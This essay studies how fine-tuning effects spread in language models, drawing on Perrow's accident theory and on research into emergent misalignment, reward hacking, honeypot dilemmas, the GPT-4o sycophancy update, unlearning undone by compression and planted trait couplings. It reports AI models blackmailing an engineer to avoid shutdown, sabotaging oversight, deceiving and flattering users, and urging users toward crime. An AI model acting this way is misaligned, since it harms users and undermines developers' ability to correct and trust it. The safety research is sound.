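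### What counts as similar to a language model

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out this relation for language models. They began with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 raised the probability of "4" for other images of 4s and for 9s that looked similar, but hardly changed its predictions for dissimilar images. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) compares this influence to a force whose effect depends on both the strength of the push and the similarity between the two examples.

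Ren and Sutherland then fine-tuned six language models, the largest with 2.8 billion weights, on 5,000 questions with preferred answers. Every 25 steps they measured the probability of other kinds of answer under each model. Rephrased versions of the preferred answers became more probable at first and then less so. Random strings of words became less probable from the start. Preferred answers to other training questions kept becoming more probable, although they answered the wrong question. Ren and Sutherland suggest this could explain some false statements by fine-tuned models, which may answer one question with phrases or facts learned for another.

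Ren and Sutherland trained a model on one type of response and measured the effect on others. The responses that ChatGPT had written all affected each other strongly, however different their meanings, so judging similarity by reading the texts may be unreliable. The researchers suspect that these responses share a style that works like a fingerprint. Such a connection is complex in Perrow's sense, since few developers would expect an answer's style to matter more than its subject.

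Probabilities also have to add up to one, which couples every answer to the others. Suppose a model gives three possible answers, A, B and C, the probabilities below, and a developer trains it against C. For simplicity, the training step acts directly on the three scores that determine the probabilities, with a learning rate of 1.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95.9% |
| B | 8% | 3.8% |
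| C, the answer the developer trains against | 2% | 0.3% |

C has lost probability, as the developer wanted, but B has lost more than half its probability and A has gained. The step raises the score of every other answer in proportion to its current probability, so A's score rises most. Ren and Sutherland call this the "squeezing effect" and found it in preference training, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. Nearly all the answers they tracked became less probable, including the preferred ones, while the model's most likely continuation became much more probable. A developer who knew only which answers the training data contained would not have expected this.

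Their analysis assumes that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training, which they checked in both settings. This influence can differ between models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about how a model should behave before the usual alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on what the earlier documents described. The coupling between two behaviors therefore depends on the particular weights, so a developer has to measure it again for each new model.

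### From insecure code to robbing a bank

In the best-known case of strong spillover, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with code that has a security flaw. The models then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with programming, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

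Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so training on code as such was not the cause. Fine-tuning on insecure code that the data presented as educational did not produce it either. The second control is more informative because it shows that insecure code alone was not enough, and that the effect also depended on the context in which the model learned to write it.

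In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result and tested how general it was. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They then asked each copy 44 questions unrelated to the training. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical, so a wish for more power did not count.

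Training on wrong answers led to broad misalignment in every field tested, while training on correct answers never did. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones. This difference may partly reflect the scoring, because models trained on obviously wrong answers more often gave absurd replies, which the researchers counted as incoherent.

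The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers and got misalignment on unrelated questions. Since a score carries far less information than a written example, they infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the network already represents it.

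Erosion of safety training, the explanation in the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, can be at most part of the reason narrow fine-tuning makes a model misaligned. Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. It already had a misalignment score of 7 percent before the fine-tuning, but this came from a few narrow areas rather than a general tendency.

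### The features that carry it

To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Record each feature's average activation on the test questions before and after fine-tuning.
2. Keep the 1,000 features that increased most.
3. Strengthen each of them in the original model and weaken it in the misaligned ones, then see whether misalignment rises and falls accordingly.
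4. Look at the texts that activate the features with the strongest effect.

Ten features stood out. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. By measuring how much it had increased, the researchers could perfectly separate the misaligned models from the others they examined. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

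This suggests how training on flawed code could change a model's answers to questions about money. A model learns many characters from its training text, and some of them give bad advice. Strengthening such a character is one way to make flawed code more probable, which lowers the loss, but the same character also answers other questions badly. In Perrow's terms, the persona feature is a common-mode connection. It is one reason why two gradients in the formula can point in similar directions despite having no obvious relation. The reasoning models provide some independent support, because after training on wrong answers they sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

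The steering experiments provide much stronger evidence than a correlation would, but one feature doesn't explain all the misbehavior. Strengthening the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while strengthening a satire feature did produce factual errors. Models fine-tuned on different data misbehaved in different ways, and none of these patterns matched the effect of any single feature.

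The spread was also not proportional to the amount of bad data. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but only once three quarters of the code examples were. The toxic persona feature had already become noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. A developer who already knew to watch that feature would have had a warning that the ordinary test did not give.

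Spillover from *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by a trick instead of doing the task, was more limited. In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. It still scored zero for misalignment on the 44 questions, but it became more deceptive, stated more falsehoods and sabotaged oversight more often. The toxic persona feature also became more active. So a model can score zero on a test of broad misalignment even when there is considerable spillover into behaviors the test does not cover.

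### One edited fact

Older research on model editing, which tries to change one fact in a network without retraining it, seemed to show even tighter coupling. ROME, a leading method at the time, does this by adding one simple component to a single feed-forward layer. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) made thousands of such edits, each to a fresh copy of the model. They used perplexity to look for serious damage, and classed a model as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 1,000.

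A single edit caused collapse in 77 cases for GPT-2-XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama2-7b. In the worst case for GPT-J, perplexity rose from 50 to more than 184,000. The model's score for predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61 percent to zero, and it did little better than guessing on a two-choice test of everyday physics. These cases were a small fraction of all the edits, and Yang and colleagues suspect earlier researchers missed them by averaging over many edits or testing only a sample.

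The usual check for side effects, called "locality", could also mislead. It measures whether the model still gives the same answers to some unrelated questions. One edit to GPT-2-XL, which attributed the Apple product Motion to Microsoft, raised perplexity from 68 to 6,275 but received a perfect locality score. Another, which changed Vanderbilt University's headquarters from Nashville to Toronto, left perplexity unchanged but received the worst possible score.

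The collapsed copy of Llama2-7b that Yang and colleagues examined had much larger changes to its weights than a stable one. Its collapse therefore did not come from a small disturbance spreading through the model, as it might if one fact were entangled with everything else. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traced the problem to the way ROME computes the change. ROME uses a list of activations, called a key, to represent the subject of the fact. Its formula combined a key averaged over texts with various opening words and a key for the subject at the very start of a text, and divided by their inner product after some rescaling. Activations at the first position in a text are unusual, so the two keys could differ greatly and their inner product could be tiny. Dividing by an inner product that is a hundred times too small makes the change to the weights a hundred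 times too large.

This explains why the hard cases for GPT-2-XL and GPT-J were mostly single common words at the start of a prompt. Newer models avoided the collapse because their software puts an extra token before every text. When the researchers removed that token, those models collapsed too. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) proposes a revised method meant to prevent the collapse. Even with the original method, ordinary edits did much less harm. After 107 of them in a row, the perplexity of Llama2-7b had risen only from 37.25 to 37.5, whereas 107 hard ones raised it above 100 billion.

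A network's collapse after one edit is therefore weak evidence that its facts are tightly coupled to each other. The damage spreads through the whole network, but it starts with a fault in the editing method, so the collapse is closer to a component failure accident than to a system accident.

### Training that stays where it is

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran into the opposite difficulty. Some of its models misbehaved in *honeypots*, fictional dilemmas where an AI can reach its goal by unethical means. In one of them, the AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried the obvious remedy, which was to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI does nothing wrong. The results were surprisingly poor:

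| Additional training data | Amount | Misbehavior in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas; the AI does nothing wrong | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons in the answers | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

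The second row shows weak spillover even between similar situations. Every example had the right outcome in a situation much like the test, yet most of the misbehavior remained. Adding reasons helped a great deal on the honeypots, but none of the training on imitation honeypots reduced misbehavior in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a finished product that Anthropic had trained partly on such dilemmas, had the same weakness. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

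The last row shows strong, beneficial spillover. In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only comments on it, so these conversations are less like the honeypots than the other training data was. But they worked as well with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did better in the audits. The quality of the answers was crucial. Claude had revised each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, and when the researchers left out that revision, the rate of misbehavior in the honeypots was 19 percent.

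Kutasov and colleagues found other limits on how well training generalizes. Most of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats, and they think it failed to carry over to situations where the model uses software tools by itself. Giving the AI in one dilemma a name other than Claude raised the rate of misbehavior, which suggests that some of the good conduct was tied to the name. But adding descriptions of tools to chat training helped in the honeypots, even though the model had no use for the tools in those chats.

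This limits what the slogan can mean. Perrow treats tight coupling as a danger because it lets trouble spread. But a developer who repairs one behavior wants the repair to spread, and here loose coupling left the fault in place except in cases similar to the test.

### Why some lessons spread

Good changes can also spread through a network. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1 percent. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5 percent in the same number of steps. That model's broad misalignment was largely gone, but it remained more likely to write insecure code than the model fine-tuned on correct code.

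A simple model suggests that the number of training topics might make the difference. The output on each topic is the sum of one weight that all topics share and one weight for that topic alone. All weights start at zero, and a developer trains the network on *n* topics until each output is 1. Each step moves the shared weight *n* times as far as the weight for any one trained topic, so the shared weight ends at *n*/(*n* + 1). The output on an untrained topic equals the shared weight, because its own weight is still zero. That output is 0.5 after training on one topic and 0.9 after training on nine.

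Greater sensitivity to the shared weight can have the same effect as variety. If the outputs are three times as sensitive to the shared weight as to the separate ones, training on a single topic gives an output of 0.9 on all the others. The effect depends on the square of the sensitivity, because a more sensitive weight changes more in training and each unit of change has more effect on the output.

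Variety fits the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that more diverse training situations improved behavior in the honeypots faster. High sensitivity to something shared fits emergent misalignment, where one kind of task was enough and the persona features are plausible candidates for the shared part. This sensitivity could also explain why reasons mattered so much. A model may need only a local change to give an answer that ignores a temptation, but explaining a principle involves features used in many situations. This last explanation is speculative, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why their methods work.

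### Can developers predict what will move?

In principle, a developer can use the gradient relation to make a prediction before any training, by computing the gradient for the planned examples and for each behavior to be protected, then looking for large inner products. For 1,000 behaviors, this requires 1,000 gradients and yields 499,500 pairs, which takes little computation compared with training the model.

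*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the relation to over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones. It examines how training on one prompt changes the model's prediction for another. Whole answers complicate the calculation because each token depends on the ones before it, so the analysis considers only the first token. This shortcut is sensible for refusals, which often begin with the same few words, but it would be of little use for deception, where the first word may not reveal that an answer is deceptive.

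Prediction has two further practical limits. The relation holds for a small step, and fine-tuning takes many, so a developer has to recompute the gradients along the way. The developer also has to list a behavior before computing its gradient, and few people would have listed robbery as a possible result of fine-tuning on bad car advice.

Comparing features before and after training partly avoids the need for a list of possible faults. When Wang and colleagues left out the test questions and compared activations only on the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had increased most. A person who read through those 100 might have become suspicious without knowing what to test for. But this works only after some training, and the researchers note that theirs was an easy case, with a short fine-tuning and an obvious fault they already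 knew about.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment among the reasons Anthropic's interpretability team has turned to present-day safety work. Developers evidently can't yet rely on such forecasts, so they mostly find out what a change has done by making it and testing the model. This is safe only if they have time to undo the change.

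### Slack in development

Developers usually have time to intervene. A training step changes every affected behavior at once, with no buffer, but the developer can pause before the next step. Software can save the weights at regular intervals, and restoring one of these *checkpoints* brings back exactly the network that existed then. A developer can also test a new model for weeks before releasing it, give it to a small group of users first, and keep the old version running.

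The operators at Three Mile Island did not have these options. In a reactor, a disturbance that spreads quickly also leaves little time to respond. When training changes a network's weights, the effects are also immediate, but developers can wait before responding.

Training is also loosely coupled in that more than one method can work. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results using the same prompts in fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning. The order of steps is less flexible, because what a model learns from fine-tuning can depend on the documents it was trained on earlier. On balance, training a model is closer to the university on Perrow's chart than to the nuclear plant, because developers can usually reverse a bad decision.

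How much slack remains depends on where the model is:

| Stage | What the developer can still do | What uses up the slack |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Stop and restore a checkpoint | Later training that depends on the fault |
| Testing | Test for longer, or retrain | Deadlines and competitors |
| Release to a few users | Withdraw the model | Faults too rare to show up |
| Release to everyone through the company's own servers | Replace the model | Harm that users have already suffered |
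| Publication of the weights | Publish a better version | Copies that nobody can recall |

If a fault enters a fifth of the way through a training run and the developer notices it only at the end, restoring the last good checkpoint discards 80 percent of the work. Fixing the finished model takes less compute but may leave part of the fault in place, as when health advice removed most of the misalignment without fully correcting the insecure code. As Wolf pointed out about refineries, a tight budget can take away slack that the technology would allow, and the same applies here.

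### When the slack disappears

Having time to fix a problem helps only if the developer knows the problem exists. Suppose a fine-tuned model behaves dangerously in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of catching this. After release, a million conversations would produce about a hundred cases. The developer can still replace the model then, as OpenAI did in 2025 with an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, but cannot undo what it has already told people or done for them.

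Training can also make misbehavior harder to detect. Kutasov and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model on imitations of a test lowers its measured rate of misbehavior without substantially reducing misbehavior in general. The developer then has a better score and less reason to use the remaining time. Lindsey reports a related concern that models' answers and written reasoning may reveal less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

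Automation could shorten the time further. Anthropic had Claude train other models on its own to improve their scores on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and flattery. A program that trains, tests and trains again can pause after every round, but the pause protects only if somebody examines the result. If the program also selects its changes by their benchmark scores, it may find the kind of narrow repair that did little for Claude outside the honeypots. Developers could keep the slack by having people review separate tests between rounds, though this would give up some of the speed that made automation attractive.

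Restoring a model from a checkpoint also does not remove a fault that has already spread to another model. Developers increasingly use one model to write training data for the next, so a bad habit could pass into the new model through those examples. Because of this risk, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write their advice data instead of the larger Claude Opus 4, which was more prone to the misbehavior they were trying to remove.

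## Do harmless changes combine into failures that none causes alone?

Almost every case of spillover that researchers have documented starts with one change, such as training a model on flawed code, that makes some unrelated behavior worse. These are cases of a single fault spreading. A system accident requires several disturbances to interact, so if normal accident theory applies to networks, changes that are harmless separately should sometimes cause a failure together. If they never do, networks don't have the kind of accident Perrow described, even if they contain many hidden connections.

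The known cases are poor evidence on whether harmless changes combine into failures, because each one pairs a side effect with a single dataset. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists five earlier studies that reported 90 datasets with unexpected effects. One dataset taught models outdated names of birds, and the models began to answer as if they lived in the 19th century. Ye and colleagues then used an automated search to produce 6,575 more such datasets. They also mention a dataset about business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which was discovered only after release.

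Such cases meet half of Perrow's definition: people did not anticipate the effects, but there was only one disturbance. Machine learning researchers who read 64 of the datasets predicted each one's effect on a model correctly 63 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent. Each dataset does interact with everything the model learned before, but that is true of all training, so it can't distinguish an accident from ordinary learning.

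### Measuring an interaction

The interaction effect works for pairs of changes to a model as well as for pairs of features: it is the result with both, minus each result alone, plus the result with neither. Suppose a developer measures how often four versions of a model misbehave:

| Version | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 5% |
| Change A alone | 7% |
| Change B alone | 8% |
| Both changes | 30% |

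A adds 2 points and B adds 3, so the rate with both would be 10 percent if their effects simply added. The interaction effect is 30 − 7 − 8 + 5 = 20 points. A developer who compares only the old model with the finished update sees the rate rise from 5 to 30 percent, and can't tell whether A, B or the combination caused the increase.

Harmless changes can easily combine into a failure in a network, because its layers multiply weights together. The smallest example has two layers with one weight each, so its output is *y* = *w*₂*w*₁*x*. If both weights are zero, raising either one to 1 leaves the output at zero, but raising both makes the output equal to the input. If each weight rises by 0.1 instead, the output is a hundredth of the input. Such interactions therefore shrink quickly as the changes get smaller, which is one reason to expect them more from large updates than from small ones.

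The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, an article on testing two medical treatments at once, gives versions of the formula for differences, ratios and odds, which can disagree. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations, and each of two changes multiplies the odds by 100. Either change alone gives a rate of about 1 percent, and both together give about 50 percent. The interaction effect is about 48 points as a difference in rates, but there is none on the scale of odds. This case is realistic because a network turns scores into probabilities so that adding to a score multiplies the odds. The difference in rates shows how much harm the combination does, but a developer who knew how each change affected the odds might have been able to predict it.

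With 1,000 test conversations per version, the 20-point estimate in the table has a standard error of about 2 points, so a 2-point interaction would be indistinguishable from chance. Retraining the same version with a different random seed adds further variation.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known candidate for a real accident of this kind is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and later described the incident in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers pleased users at the expense of honesty. They flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions added to every conversation,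 and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's usual procedure is close to what Perrow warned about. Engineers make many small adjustments to training, test each one separately, and then combine them in one model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may together have tipped the model into sycophancy. One of them was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

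An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1.0 higher than a flattering one, and each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.6 higher. Adding one new signal leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.4, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, and training begins to reinforce it.

If this is roughly what happened, the rewards interacted when they were added together, before any weight had changed, and the network then learned the behavior that the total rewarded. Such a failure would be a system accident in the training process and would be little evidence about whether behaviors are entangled inside the network.

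Several checks failed to stop the release. Results were generally good on the offline tests, which OpenAI runs on stored questions before any user sees a model. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

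The explanation can't be confirmed because OpenAI didn't publish any of the four sycophancy rates in the formula. It gave no rate for the old version, the finished update, or a version with one change alone. The changes looked beneficial on the tests that OpenAI had, so the feedback signal could have passed those tests even if it caused the whole problem by itself.

Other accounts point to a single cause. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that OpenAI's teams examined the parts of the update and concluded that training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. It also reports that the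 version OpenAI restored was sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. The rate of sycophancy without any of the April changes was therefore probably well above zero, and the update may have strengthened an existing tendency.

These accounts don't rule out an interaction, since the feedback signal may have caused the sycophancy only because other changes had weakened the check on it. But one dominant cause explains the published facts at least as well. The case also isn't Perrow's purest kind of system accident, in which nobody makes a serious mistake. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had discussed the sycophancy before the release, and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

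OpenAI may still have the evidence to settle the matter. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that engineers had made many versions of the update with slightly different recipes. If OpenAI kept them, it could measure sycophancy in each. It could also retrain the update several times, leaving out a different ingredient each time. If removing the feedback signal eliminated the sycophancy and removing anything else made no difference, the single-cause account would be right. If removing any one of several ingredients eliminated it, those ingredients must have worked together.

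Harmless changes to a prompt can also combine badly, even when the weights stay the same. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of its programming tool, Claude Code, to make answers shorter. Anthropic removed the instruction four days later and reports that "in combination with other prompt changes, it hurt coding quality". Anthropic gives no separate results for each instruction, so this is again the company's judgment. But a prompt is much easier to investigate than an update to the weights, because a developer can delete one line and run the same model again.

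The tool had other faults in the same period, each affecting different users at different times. Together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic's tests did not reproduce at first. Mixed symptoms also confused the operators at Three Mile Island, but faults can overlap in time without interacting.

### The goblins

Beginning with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175 percent after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025.

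The first clue came with GPT-5.4, when "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered, accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many of these mentions as any other response. OpenAI then compared answers that contained creature words with answers to the same training problems that did not. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, the reward for sounding nerdy was higher on average for the answers with creature words.

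OpenAI had applied that reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. Yet during training, creature words also became more common without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. They were less common in the other personalities to begin with, but the effect of the reward spilled over because all the personalities used the same weights.

The words "goblin" and "gremlin" may also have spread through training data, because developers reuse models' answers in later fine-tuning. OpenAI found many examples containing both words in the data for GPT-5.5. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

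The evidence is better for the path through the weights than for the path through data. OpenAI tracked creature words during training and saw them rise where it had given no reward. It also showed that the words were present in the data, but this doesn't establish how much difference they made. GPT-5.5 mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so the old reward might have affected it directly. Four training runs, with and without the reward and with and without creature words in the reused answers, could separate the two paths, but OpenAI reports no such comparison.

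The goblins most likely came from one fault that spread, a reward that favored creature words by mistake. Reusing answers would have had nothing to amplify without that reward, so the two may well have a positive interaction effect. But reusing answers is a normal part of development that spread the fault, not a second failure. The goblins therefore don't meet the book's definition of a system accident, though they might meet Perrow's looser 1981 definition, which allowed a single source.

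The case does show one of Perrow's marks of complexity, a feedback loop that is hard to see. When OpenAI found the cause, it removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to the prompt of its programming tool.

### Edits, forgetting and compression

Controlled experiments can provide the comparisons that are missing from these stories. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest set, covering 417 combinations of three kinds of change that developers make to finished models: editing facts, making models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, and compressing them, either by setting some weights to zero or by storing weights with fewer digits. Most of the experiments used Llama-3 8B.

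The results from Kolbeinsson and colleagues on order are the most useful here. If two changes to the weights were fixed in advance and simply added together, their order would not matter. The table shows how well edited facts survived some of the combinations, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each row lists an editing method first. The scores are calculated from the error and the order effect reported for each pair.

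| Combination | Better order | Worse order |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, and unlearning by RMU | 100 | 99 |
| Fine-tuning, and unlearning by gradient difference | 99 | 32 |
| MEMIT, and compression by AWQ | 93 | 92 |
| MEMIT, and compression by Wanda | 95 | 71 |
| Fine-tuning, and compression by GPTQ | 79 | 43 |

Some pairs of methods hardly affect each other, while others interfere badly, even when they combine the same two kinds of change. There is also no simple rule for which change to make first. Editing first worked better with GPTQ, while compressing first worked better with AWQ. An editing method computes its change from the model's current weights, so it makes a different change to a compressed model than to an uncompressed one.

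A general knowledge test would often have missed the problem. Changing the order of MEMIT and Wanda changed the score on the edited facts by 24 points but barely affected the score on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions.

In most of these failures, one change spoils another. This differs from two harmless changes producing a new misbehavior, but it can be just as dangerous if the spoiled change was a safety measure. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that, with unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful, models retained on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After ordinary compression to four bits per weight, they retained 83 percent.

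The likely reason is rounding. If unlearning lowers a weight from 0.52 to 0.47 and compression then rounds it to the nearest tenth, the weight becomes 0.5, the same value it would have had without unlearning. The interaction effect must be large. If the original model's knowledge is 100, unlearning alone leaves 21, compression alone leaves *q*, and both together leave 83, then the effect is 83 − 21 − *q* + 100, or 162 − *q*. Compression is very unlikely to add knowledge, so *q* is at most about 100 and the effect is at least about 62 points. A developer who tested the model after unlearning, found it safe and then compressed it to save memory would restore most of the removed knowledge.

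### Merging models

*Model merging* looks like an even more direct test. Developers fine-tune several copies of a model for different tasks and then combine them, in the simplest case by averaging their weights. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) merged two copies of a small model, one trained to grade how harmful a prompt is and one trained to refuse harmful prompts.

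| Model | Harm graded correctly | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% |
| Trained to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% |
| Average of the two | 12.7% | 81.1% |

The merged model kept most of its ability to refuse but lost most of its ability to judge harm. Three other ways of merging gave similar results. Comparing the weights would not have revealed an obvious conflict, because the two changes were almost at right angles. The refusal training had changed each layer's weights four to five times as much as the other training had, and Choudhary and colleagues think this difference in size explains the result. When they retrained the refusing model on less data, to match the other model, the ability to judge harm still collapsed under three of the four methods.

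The formula does not apply directly to these numbers, because averaging two models halves each change and the merged model never contained both at full strength. A fair comparison needs a model with half of the grading change and nothing else, and that model might also grade badly. The original model scored 0.3 percent, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four grades, which suggests that it did not answer in the required form. Half of the grading change may not be enough to teach it that form.

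In the largest study of merging, *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged 25 random groups of eight fine-tuned models. In two thirds of the groups, the worst-affected task lost more than 30 percent of its performance, and only one group kept every task within 10 percent. The same caution applies here with more force, because averaging eight models reduces each change to an eighth. They did find that differences in the models' activations predicted well which tasks would collapse, while conflicts between the weight changes barely predicted it. A developer looking for dangerous combinations would therefore do better to compare the models' activations than their weight changes.

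### Two rounds of training

The clearest evidence for a true interaction comes from *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first trained models on made-up documents about a fictional character with two traits. One such character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from having human friends. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to show only the first trait, using examples that answered science questions in Ducky's style and were not about friendship.

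| Training | Responses showing the second trait |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| Documents alone | 0% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 0% |
| Both | 23% to 93% |

The range in the last row covers three characters and two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B. The other three results are zero, so the interaction effect equals the last row. After both rounds, the model with Ducky's style began suggesting that users let their friendships fade. Another model, fine-tuned to express interest in quantum mechanics, gave subjugating humanity as its goal, as the character in its documents did.

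Hahm and colleagues also tested whether the second round of training had to match the first. When they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on a trait that was only similar, such as an interest in chemistry, the unwanted behavior appeared in at most 10 percent of responses, compared with 49 to 93 percent after the matching training. The fault can therefore stay hidden through many updates until a particular one triggers it. This resembles the closed valves at Three Mile Island, which did no harm for two days, until the plant needed the emergency pumps.

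The connection can also pass through an intermediate trait. In another experiment, some documents linked a duck-like style with discouraging friendships, and others linked discouraging friendships with recommending whisky. After training on the style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64 percent of responses. With the other two characters, the trait at the end of the chain appeared in 71 and 100 percent of responses. No document mentioned both the first trait and the last, so nobody could have found the link by checking the documents one at a time.

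Overlap between the traits' directions in the activations does not fully explain this. Hahm and colleagues also brought out the second trait by steering the model toward the first. When they removed the second trait's direction from the steering, the trait still appeared in up to 60 to 80 percent of responses.

The two changes may not both have been harmless. The documents had no visible effect on the model's behavior, but they described an alien planning to conquer humanity, which would have given anyone who read them some warning. The researchers also created the connection deliberately, by telling the model in 1,000 documents that the two traits belong together. The experiment shows that training can produce such an interaction, but not how often ordinary data does so.

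A related experiment shows how easily a later change can cancel an earlier one. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models choose ships for trade routes. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about following a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When fairness and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favored profit cut this to 13 percent. In conversation, both versions still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about equally often, so only asking about their values would not have revealed the difference.

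Those 164 examples openly favored profit, so a careful reader could have guessed the direction of the effect, though not its size. The result is therefore closer to a small fault disabling a safety device than to two harmless changes causing a new failure.

### How many clear cases?

A clear case needs results for all four versions of the model (with neither change, with each alone and with both), with both changes at full strength and a failure that appears only when they are together. By this standard, only the study by Hahm and colleagues shows new misbehavior. It covers six artificial combinations of character and model, and the behavior that emerged was harmful in four of them. There are more cases in which one useful change undoes another, and the most worrying is compression after unlearning. No company has published results that establish an interaction in a model the public used,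 although the GPT-4o update may have been a case of this.

This small number is weak evidence that interactions are rare, because hardly anybody has looked for them. A systematic search could use ordinary datasets and small models:

1. Choose datasets that each leave a wide range of behaviors unchanged.
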